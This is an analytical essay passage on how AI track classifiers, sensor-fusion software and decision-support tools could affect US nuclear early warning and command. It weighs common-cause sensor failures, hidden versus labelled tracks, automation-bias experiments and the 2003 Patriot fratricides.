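Specialists worry least about using AI for maintenance. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, reports that Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command proposed using past data to predict faults and plan upgrades. The likely failure is that the software rates a worn part as sound and the part stays in service. Participants in an earlier workshop, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), saw little risk in such tools and thought they could improve safety.

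A component that labels tracks can introduce errors about the outside world into the warning chain. It can mistake a cloud for a missile or a missile for a cloud, but the operator can still see the track and disagree. If the component also hides the track, the operator doesn't know there is anything to disagree with.

Fusion software can also count the same evidence twice. In the earlier alarm calculation, a prior probability of attack of 1 in 1,000 rose to about 50% after one alarm. If the same reading reaches the software by two routes and is treated as two independent alarms, the probability rises to 99.9%. A user who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the software counted a reading twice.

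Software recommendations raise the problem seen in Payne's war games. Nobody can check the answer against the facts, and the most harmful mistake may be leaving out an option. Some recommendations also depend on guesses about an enemy's intentions. According to SIPRI, AI can do well at predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but may fail when it has to infer intentions from actions.

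The attraction of decision-support software is speed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that when a president asked how to carry out a decision, he would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. Saltini and colleagues write that software at Strategic Command and NORAD already presents options and their consequences to leaders, though they don't say that it uses machine learning. Under time pressure, leaders may treat the first option listed as a recommendation, even though it isn't formally one.

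"Changing alert levels" here means raising the readiness of nuclear forces. According to Saltini and colleagues, software in the American system already classifies initial warnings and passes them upward when the data cross preset thresholds, but this only summons people to a screen or a call. If software sent bombers to new airfields because of a false warning, a rival could see the move and might raise its own readiness. If it did, the first country's sensors would pick up real military activity that seemed to support the false warning.

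Automatic launch removes the last person who could refuse, and American officials reject it. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear matters for the Air Force staff, said at Rose's panel that a human, the president, would always make the decision.

One proposed use does not fit on the ladder because it comes after the decision. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the same audience that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. An error could delay a genuine order or block an order to cease firing. Neuman argued that no human operator could work out the safest path, but also that a human must stay in the loop in case the data were corrupted. That person could confirm that the message was intact but would have little basis for judging the path.

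### One classifier on two rungs

Public accounts differ on whether the Space Force's false-track classifier hides doubtful tracks from operators or only labels them, and these are different degrees of integration. Sodders, writing for the Space Force, says the aim is to "reduce false events presented to operators". Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the project, said that eliminating false tracks was essential during a conflict. She wanted to cut what operators must read until "all they have to do is make the final decision", which sounds like hiding tracks. But Northrop's John Stengel told C4ISRNET that operators would still see doubtful tracks, which is labelling.

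Both descriptions could be accurate if the software has two thresholds, one for hiding tracks that are almost certainly false and another for marking doubtful ones. But they can't both apply to the same track, and the software saves the promised work only if operators stop examining most false tracks. Suppose the screen still showed all 6,500 tracks a month, with about 5,200 marked "false". Operators who kept checking those 5,200 would save little time. If they stopped checking them, marking a track "false" would have the same effect as hiding it, even if the software was designed only to mark tracks.

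Where the software runs matters too. Reim reported that the plan was to build it into the satellites' ground stations. If it deleted a track there, the track might never reach the analysts and programs further along the chain.

Hiding tracks also makes the classifier's mistakes harder for its engineers to find. They learn about an error when an operator overrules a label, but if the software hides a missile, nobody records the error unless someone later compares the software's rejections with radar data or reports of launches. The classifier's record could therefore look perfect. If a hidden missile entered Northrop Grumman's training archive as a false track, the next version would be trained to reject similar missiles with more confidence.

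Checking a random sample of rejected tracks would do little to reveal missed missiles. Even if the classifier missed 3.6% of real missiles, the upper limit estimated earlier, only about one rejected track in 27,000 would be a missile. Someone who checked 100 tracks a month would take about 22 years, on average, to find one. Comparing every rejected track with known launches would work much better.

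Engineers can keep the two functions separate. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* presents a research system for infrared satellite data in which a probabilistic classifier and a false-data filter are separate components. A buyer could use such a system's labels without its filter. A programmer could also send the classifier's score directly to another program, with no screen in between. The Pentagon is now looking for threat-analysis software with that kind of direct link.

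### The Pentagon's threat-fusion engine

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings in technology from commercial companies. Its call for proposals *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (deadline 24 September 2026) sets out requirements for AI software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats.

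*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the software as a tool for missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. DIU does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear command in its call. The call is a request to industry, so it is not evidence that such software is in service.

The call is still a useful example because it leaves open how much authority the software has. The software's alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In the first arrangement, a person must approve an output before it takes effect; in the second, a person supervises and can step in; in the third, the process runs without human approval or supervision. A customer could therefore buy the product for one arrangement and use it in another. DIU also wants the software to provide both displays for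 people and machine-to-machine links "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

The software must show its results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. This limit applies to the computer and sets no deadline for a human decision. If fusing the data used to take a minute and now takes five seconds, a warning team with three minutes would have 55 seconds more to think. Over a machine-to-machine link, however, the next program could act before anyone had finished reading the alert. Participants in the 2025 workshop also feared that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, and so use up the time saved.

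Some of the requirements would make errors easier to catch. DIU asks for transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from, which could reveal that two apparent confirmations had the same source. Other requirements make checking harder. DIU wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", which people will struggle to verify in seconds. It also wants "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded, although a well-calibrated program ought to become less confident as its data get worse.

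The expected workload is also uneven. The normal flow is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about five gigabytes, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. One likely cause of such a burst is a large missile attack, and developers have the least real data for that situation.

A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition, and several Pentagon organisations could then use the software. Nothing public shows that a nuclear warning centre would be one of them.

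### Influence from outside the nuclear system

Indirect integration is when AI outside NC3 can still affect a nuclear decision, for example through shared equipment. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. If an AI missile-defence tool misidentified a conventional missile as a nuclear one and its output was shared, the mistake could reach the president's advisers, even though nobody had approved the tool for nuclear use.

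AI can also influence nuclear decisions through intelligence reports. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The false report about the Chinese ship shows why a label at the source might not be enough, because a finding can lose its label each time someone rewrites or summarises it.

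AI in conventional weapons can also affect nuclear forces physically. SIPRI cites Ukrainian strikes with AI-enabled drones on Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. A narrow component that guides a drone has no connection to NC3, but it can help destroy a sensor that would correct a false alarm.

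Fear of such attacks may matter even if they never happen. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably find mobile launchers or submarines, the country that owns them might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first. SIPRI is more cautious about predicting such a threat in the near term, because an attacker would also have to destroy many hardened and scattered targets. It expects large, varied arsenals to survive and sees more danger for small ones.

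Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3, but that indirect integration was "all but certain". This seems to contradict Mishra and the 2025 workshop, whose participants said AI was already used in early warning and signal processing. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions. Software that sorts tracks at a satellite ground station can count as part of NC3 or as a neighbouring system that supplies it, and older rule-based programs may or may not count as AI.

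The boundary affects which components a promise of human control covers. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes Cotton's promise to Congress to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. A broad reading of "informing" would cover a track filter and perhaps an intelligence analyst's chatbot, while a narrow one might cover only the final briefing.

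### Does risk rise with every rung?

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop broadly thought that the danger grows steadily as AI moves closer to a launch. They placed maintenance and early warning among the low-stakes uses, and planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones. But *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the same organisation, groups early warning with decision support as having "significantly higher stakes" than modelling how warheads age.

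The two documents partly concern different software. The workshop gave its low rating to established programs that merge streams of warning data, while the memo is largely about generative models that may invent facts. Still, "early warning" covers everything from a label on a screen to an automatic alert, so a single rating for all of it is of little use.

Workshop participants were also less worried about outputs that people can check without time pressure. By that standard, a war plan drafted with AI in peacetime and reviewed by officers for months could be safer than a track label that an operator has to judge in seconds, even though the plan is higher on the ladder. This is true only if the review is serious, because a flaw that survives it may go unnoticed until a crisis.

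The hidden-track filter is the clearest exception. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not people remain in the decision-making loop. To use invented numbers, if a tool for recommending responses is wrong once in 100 uses and its users catch 99% of its errors, one bad recommendation in 10,000 gets through. A filter that wrongly discards one real missile in 1,000, with nobody able to notice, makes mistakes a tenth as often, but its uncorrected error rate is ten times as high. The recommending tool may still be the greater risk overall because a bad recommendation could do far more damage, but its position on the ladder alone doesn't establish that.

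Maintenance software has the lowest degree of integration, but it can still be dangerous depending on where it is used. A malfunctioning chip caused the false warnings of 1980. A program that had rated that chip as healthy, and so delayed its replacement, would have contributed to a nuclear alert.

Some components that act on their own make the system safer. The error check that the GAO described after the 1980 alarms can reject a corrupted message automatically, and it would be foolish to make an officer approve each rejection during an attack. But automatic blocking also has risks. Hays describes the two basic demands on nuclear command as "always" and "never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never without that order. Wrongly blocking a genuine order, or the correction of a false warning, is a different kind of failure from letting a corrupted message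 through. The ladder measures how much a component may do on its own, not which kind of mistake it tends to make.

The claim that risk rises with integration is more convincing when one component gains authority and everything else stays the same. If a label becomes a filter, or a filter's output starts to trigger alerts, the system loses a chance to catch that component's errors. The change could still be worthwhile if the people it replaced were introducing more errors than they caught, but someone would have to measure that first. Comparing two different components requires more information: how often each one is wrong, who would notice, how long they would have, and what the error would cause.

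This is also a reason to doubt rules that limit only how far AI may be integrated. SIPRI has suggested that red lines should also cover which kinds of AI states use in and around their nuclear forces. The 2026 roundtable report also warns of "function creep", in which a tool introduced for a support task gradually takes on more sensitive ones. It recommends that agencies require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a tool's role expands in this way. For the false-track classifier, the rule would have to cover even a change to a display setting, because that could hide tracks that were previously only labelled.

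## Whether separate sensors stay independent

American missile warning has long relied on dual phenomenology, the cross-check between infrared satellites and radar. US senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the false alarms of June 1980, called it "a fundamental and critical design feature" of the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

The cross-check works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. In October 1979, for example, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch. The rocket body's engine was not burning, so an infrared satellite should not have detected a launch.

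A second sensor is much less useful when the danger is mistaking a real missile launch for an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual enough for NORAD to call in senior officers. Satellites and radar could both have tracked that missile correctly without showing that it was part of an exercise.

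### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an infrared system and a radar system each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a given occasion. If their failures are independent, a false alarm from one doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from the other. There is then a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that both give a false alarm on the same occasion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

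Now suppose that a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a fault in software they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It causes both systems to give a false alarm together once in 10,000 occasions (1/10 × 1/1,000). Joint false alarms are now about 100 times as common, though each system gives no more false alarms than before.

If *p* is each system's chance of a false alarm and *s* is the share of false alarms with a common cause, then:

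P(both wrong) = *s* × *p* + [(1 − *s*) × *p*]²

The table also shows how likely an attack is when both systems sound an alarm, assuming that the prior chance of attack is 1 in 100,000 and that each system detects 99% of attacks.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Both systems give a false alarm | Two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 83% |
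| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 9% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

A president who believed the systems were independent would therefore put the chance of an attack at 91%, but if the systems shared a tenth of their false alarms, the chance would be 9%. Testing each system on its own can't reveal the difference, because each system's false-alarm rate is the same in every row of the table.

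Software that reduces each system's false alarms can make false agreement between them more common. Suppose the two systems start out independent, and a government gives both new software that cuts their false alarms by 80%, to 1 in 5,000. If a tenth of the remaining false alarms have a common cause, both systems will give a false alarm together about once in 50,000 occasions, 20 times as often as before. The upgrade makes false agreement rarer only if fewer than about 1 in 200 of the remaining false alarms have a common cause.

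### How machine learning can link two sensors

*Redundancy Killers*, an engineering paper, separates failures with a common outside cause from cascading failures, in which one failure causes another. Machine learning can add both kinds to a warning system.

Shared training data can cause separate sensors to make the same errors. An infrared classifier and a radar classifier use very different measurements, but developers may have to train both on the same few missile tests or the same simulator. If the simulator gets a new missile's flight path wrong, both classifiers learn the mistake. Labels can also carry errors from one sensor to the other. If engineers label old radar tracks using satellite reports from the time, they train the radar classifier to agree with the satellites, even where the satellites were wrong.

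Shared processing software could also make separate sensors fail together. A wrong clock correction, for instance, could shift the satellite and radar data together, so that they still matched. According to Hayes, the 2011 Strategic Command manual describes two ground sites that run in parallel for the infrared satellites, one of them as a backup. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but if both sites run the same version of the software, they will have the same bugs.

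A fusion model combines evidence from several sensors, which can hide a disagreement between them. One simple method converts each sensor's score into odds and multiplies them. Suppose the infrared data give a score of 0.99 for "missile", or odds of 99 to 1, and the radar data give only 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. If a missile and a false track were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are about 42 to 1, a score of 0.98. An officer who saw only this score could easily think both sensors had confirmed the missile, even though the radar data pointed the other way. A rule that required each sensor to score above 0.5 would have withheld confirmation.

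Richter and Tom warn that fused verdicts can make it harder to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor. They add that operators with little time may rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

Cueing, in which one sensor's output is used to aim another, can cause cascading failures. A cued radar can find a faint object sooner by searching a small patch of sky and accepting weaker echoes there. Suppose this raises its chance of a false alarm in that patch from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The radar would then confirm a false satellite alarm 20 times as often as it would without the cue. Hays asks how anyone can assure the safety of nuclear systems when AI helps with sensor fusion and cueing, and warns that automation could speed up a response so much that it bypasses the sensors needed to confirm the first report.

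Ordinary software can create all these links too. But engineers can find a shared program on a system diagram, while two separately built classifiers can learn the same mistake without sharing any code.

### Pathfinder and common ground software

NORAD's Pathfinder is a much-cited example of sensor fusion. Mishra and Reiner present it as part of the early-warning systems for incoming nuclear weapons, but the article they cite, C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021), is about threats in North American airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes an air-defence tool, known as Air Threat Response. Its prototype took in live radar, air-traffic signals, flight plans and weather data, and matched detections that came from the same airborne object.

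Bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons, so air defence still matters for nuclear warning. But these accounts are not evidence that Pathfinder helps judge whether ballistic missiles are on their way.

Pathfinder's best-known success came on recorded data from 2015, when a gyrocopter flew into Washington. C4ISRNET reports that General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, told an Air Force Association symposium that no single system had detected the aircraft at the time, but that Pathfinder easily found it in the recordings. Defense Daily reports that he also said about 98% of the data from one set of radars had previously gone unanalysed.

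The replay shows that useful evidence was going unused, but it is a weak test of warning because the developers knew that the gyrocopter was there, and neither article gives the number of false tracks that Pathfinder produced from the same data. The evidence on speed is also weak. The head of the Defense Innovation Unit said that Pathfinder had cut minutes from a decision that operators had about 12 minutes to make, but the program's director had earlier told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had no figures to show whether it sped up the work.

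US Central Command has since used Pathfinder's algorithms to find drones in radar data that operators would normally treat as clutter, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. If two commands use the same algorithms and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

According to public accounts, Pathfinder can fuse data from more than 300 sensors. It is not public whether these include infrared warning satellites or the large radars that watch for ballistic missiles, whether operators can see each sensor's own result, or whether the fused picture reaches the teams that assess missile attacks. The contractor planned to add space surveillance and classified sources, so even an answer from 2021 might now be out of date.

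FORGE, the new ground software for missile-warning satellites, raises the same issue more directly. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a manager quoted by Sodders, said FORGE would process all its data centrally and operators could match a satellite detection with information from ground radar. FORGE is also due to take in data from the upgraded early-warning radars, which provide the second kind of evidence for dual phenomenology. The satellites and radars would still rely on different physics, but their data could pass through some of the same software before reaching an operator.

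The plan may not end the separation. The radars may keep their own direct route to the command centres, and FORGE may process the two kinds of data in separate programs. The 2011 manual rated infrared and radar coverage separately, so officials could then at least tell when one was missing. No public document shows whether that practice continues under FORGE, and the rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified.

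### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of accidents in complicated systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain its two main ideas in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both properties.

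He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* and found that the history of near-accidents supported it better than more optimistic theories. His later paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examines how backups can backfire. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan uses the example of aircraft engines and assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines.

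In a hypothetical example, each aircraft engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and some failures, such as fires, spread to the other engines. A plane with one engine loses all power on 10 flights in 10,000. With two engines the figure falls to about eight, nearly all of them from failures that spread. With three it rises to 12, because there are more engines that can start such a failure. Sagan notes that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

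Adding sensors to a warning system involves a similar tradeoff. Each new sensor can expose errors in the others, but it can also feed bad data into the shared picture. With more than 300 inputs, Pathfinder could be very robust or very fragile, depending on how well its software limits the effect of a bad one.

Sagan also describes how people can take bigger risks because they trust a backup. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, managers worried that the cold would affect a rubber seal. They were reassured by a second seal behind it, but the cold stiffened both. A government could make the same mistake if it relied more on launch under attack because two sensors now agreed more often.

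High-reliability theory offers a more hopeful view. Its proponents studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attribute this record to extensive redundancy, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses and leaders who make safety a priority.

Some of this record exists for the American warning system. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have been threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level of conference, and no event had ever led to the highest. NORAD changed its equipment and procedures after the June 1980 alarms, which is the kind of learning the theory recommends.

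Dulac and colleagues are not persuaded by the comparison, arguing that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and leave space between aircraft, which gives them time to correct mistakes. A warning team can't delay a missile the way an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism, because engineers can make a system safer by simplifying it or loosening its connections instead of adding backups. This is the most useful position for sensor fusion, since most of the links that fusion adds are optional.

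One of them, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, goes further in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), pointing out that accidents can happen when no part has failed. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software, following its specification, treated a normal burst of noise from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines. Calculations like the one above would miss such an accident because they count only failures of individual parts.

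Leveson concludes that AI has no place in NC3, because nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough. Her argument is strong against a fusion model that many other programs depend on, but weaker against a small filter whose output people can ignore. Her examples also show that separation can cause problems. An analysis of an American missile-defence system found that the commands to enable and disable firing could travel on different channels and arrive in the wrong order.

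### When fusion helps

Comparing sensors has stopped false alarms from going further. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) reports that officers checked the warning satellites during the 1979 alarm and found no sign of a launch. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received data on submarine-launched missiles both directly from the sensors and through NORAD. Only the data from NORAD showed an attack.

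Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the two versions under most conditions before alerting crews. This comparison was possible only because one version bypassed the faulty equipment. Data from the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles had no such bypass and reached the other command posts only through NORAD.

Fusion software could make these comparisons constantly and much faster than people can. If a radar reported 20 missiles and no satellite had detected a launch, the software could flag the radar as possibly faulty. When only two sensors are compared, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. A third sensor can help settle the question, provided it does not share a fault with either of the others.

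Fusion can also find objects that each sensor would miss on its own, as in the gyrocopter case. Suppose four sensors each pick up a faint signal that multiplies the odds of a real aircraft by ten. Together they multiply the odds by 10,000, but only if the signals are independent. If all four come from the same flock of birds, they may be little stronger evidence than one signal. The benefits of fusion therefore depend on the same assumption of independence as dual phenomenology.

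Fusing sensor data should be most useful when errors are mostly random noise or faults in one sensor, and when users can still see what each sensor reported. Much of the clutter on an ordinary day fits this description. Fusion should be more dangerous when errors come from shared software, shared training data or a weapon new to all the classifiers, and when officials treat the fused result as confirmation. A first attack with an unfamiliar missile could meet all of these conditions.

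A government can use fusion to search for possible missiles and still require separate infrared and radar assessments before anyone calls a warning confirmed. Requiring both takes longer and makes missed launches more likely. If each system independently misses 1% of missiles, requiring detection by both raises the miss rate to about 2%. A state that worries most about missing an attack therefore has a reason to accept a strong fused score instead.

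China may be choosing to combine data from its separate sensors, judging by the Chinese research on sensor fusion that Richter and Tom describe. In their view, using a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor, or treating the fused result only as advice, would suggest that China keeps its sources apart. They found few such signs in Chinese military writing, though published papers would be unlikely to describe secret rules for confirming an attack.

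## What a human check can catch

When sensors and software share an error, the last safeguard is a person who notices it. But a person at a console can correct a component only if they see the case, have time to examine it, have information the component lacks, and are free to disagree.

The table applies these conditions to two versions of a track classifier. One hides the tracks it rejects, and the other leaves every track on the screen with a confidence score.

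| Condition | Hides rejected tracks | Shows every track with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the case | Not if the software has hidden it | Yes, but may not look at low scores |
| Has time | More time for each track still on the screen | About three minutes in Blair's timetable, shared among all the tracks |
| Has information the component lacks | Perhaps, but no reason to use it on a track nobody can see | Only with raw data, another sensor or knowledge of the context |
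| Is free to disagree | Has nothing to disagree with if the track is hidden | Depends on orders, training and the penalty for being wrong |

A person working behind a filter is therefore a check on its false alarms but not on its missed launches.

With a confidence score, the hardest condition to meet is having separate information, because the score comes from the same measurements as the track. If operators see only the score and have orders to report anything above 0.9, they are applying a rule that software could apply. Falcone and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional sergeant at Buckley who used to check every warning against the sensor's settings and raw data. New machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible, and he has less than two minutes to report, so he can't look for the mistake he suspects.

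Even with full authority to overrule the software, a cautious operator has a reason to accept its missile warnings. An operator who passes on a false alarm can hope that someone further up will catch it, but one who dismisses a real attack may have made a catastrophic mistake.

### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to use an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

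After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because half of the advice was correct. Participants also changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested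 human, so people don't defer only to machines.

The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts who have their own grounds for a judgement.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public.

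The clearest results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers in response to a well-tested adviser as to one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction.

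This is encouraging evidence for training, but it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge they can't prove what caused the difference. None of the other factors in their model, including knowledge of AI and practice scores, predicted who would follow bad advice.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret. The design should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice among the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the paper reports 516, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. If so, the true rate of aversion is lower, and the automation-bias estimates would also be too low for people who started with the right answer.

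The experiment could test only errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, matter more for a component that rejects tracks.

### When the machine gives the all-clear

The closest evidence on such errors comes from computer security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own software, but the test measured the relevant kind of error.

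In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the software's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. A third had the emails in the same order but didn't know that AI was involved. The software had classified all of these emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by marking a harmless email malicious and a malicious one harmless.

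Analysts who saw the software's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. They missed 54% of its false alarms, which was not significantly more than the 48% missed by analysts without AI. People kept checking the alarms but checked less carefully when the software marked an email as safe.

The 46% comes from only about 56 decisions, one per analyst. The wrongly cleared email was also always among the last 20 in the AI group's queue, so tiredness may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result points to a weakness in the design that leaves rejected missile tracks on the screen with a label. Operators can see a wrongly rejected missile, but they may not look closely because of the label.

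Bono argues the opposite for email, that companies should let the software close the cases it considers harmless because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. But the analysts still caught 54% of the errors that this policy would have hidden from them. If a classifier wrongly rejected one real missile in 100, operators who caught the same share of errors would reduce that to about one in 217. The extra work may not be worthwhile for a company handling thousands of emails, but a missile-warning centre has much more to lose from one mistake.

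Operators might also do worse than the analysts. In the trial, one in 20 emails the software had cleared was malicious. Missiles would be far rarer among rejected tracks, at most about one in 27,000 by the earlier estimate, so an operator would have little reason to keep looking.

### How far the findings carry over

No public experiment has tested automation bias among missile-warning crews. The closest groups differ from them in ways that push in both directions.

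Warning crews know their equipment and train for the task, so they should rely less on advice than people who can barely do it. They also work in teams, while every participant in these experiments decided alone. But the experiments were short. The West Point survey, which earned cadets a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points, took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure how attention fades over months of correct results. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a better classifier may get a weaker human check.

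Expertise does not guarantee a reliable check either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes from a case study of pilots that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training made 32 intelligence analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones, across 2,544 judgements. The analysts received no advice from a machine, so the study is evidence that training can improve a visual skill, but not that it prevents automation bias.

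Studies of chatbots apply less directly. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research at Wharton in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Nicholas Clark, a retired Army colonel writing in CTC Sentinel (2025), cites a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT increasingly copied and pasted. A chatbot supplies an argument along with its answer, unlike a track classifier, which supplies a label, so these findings are more relevant to an officer reading an AI summary of an alert than to an operator looking at a score.

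The experiments suggest that people will sometimes follow a wrong label, that training can help, and that a false all-clear is harder to catch than a false alarm. Their percentages are not estimates of how often a warning crew would make a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The strongest evidence about trained crews comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on the system since the late 1970s, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against these aircraft.

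The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad and covered many such missiles from around the world. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed, probably without the crew knowing.

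The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They saw the track only with the computer's label on it. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have identified the aircraft. They were free to hold fire, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

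Commanders then added a human check by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Electromagnetic interference later produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

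That officer had the authority to stop the launch and was acting as the safeguard, but he either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. A human check therefore also depends on people understanding how the machine will respond to their orders.

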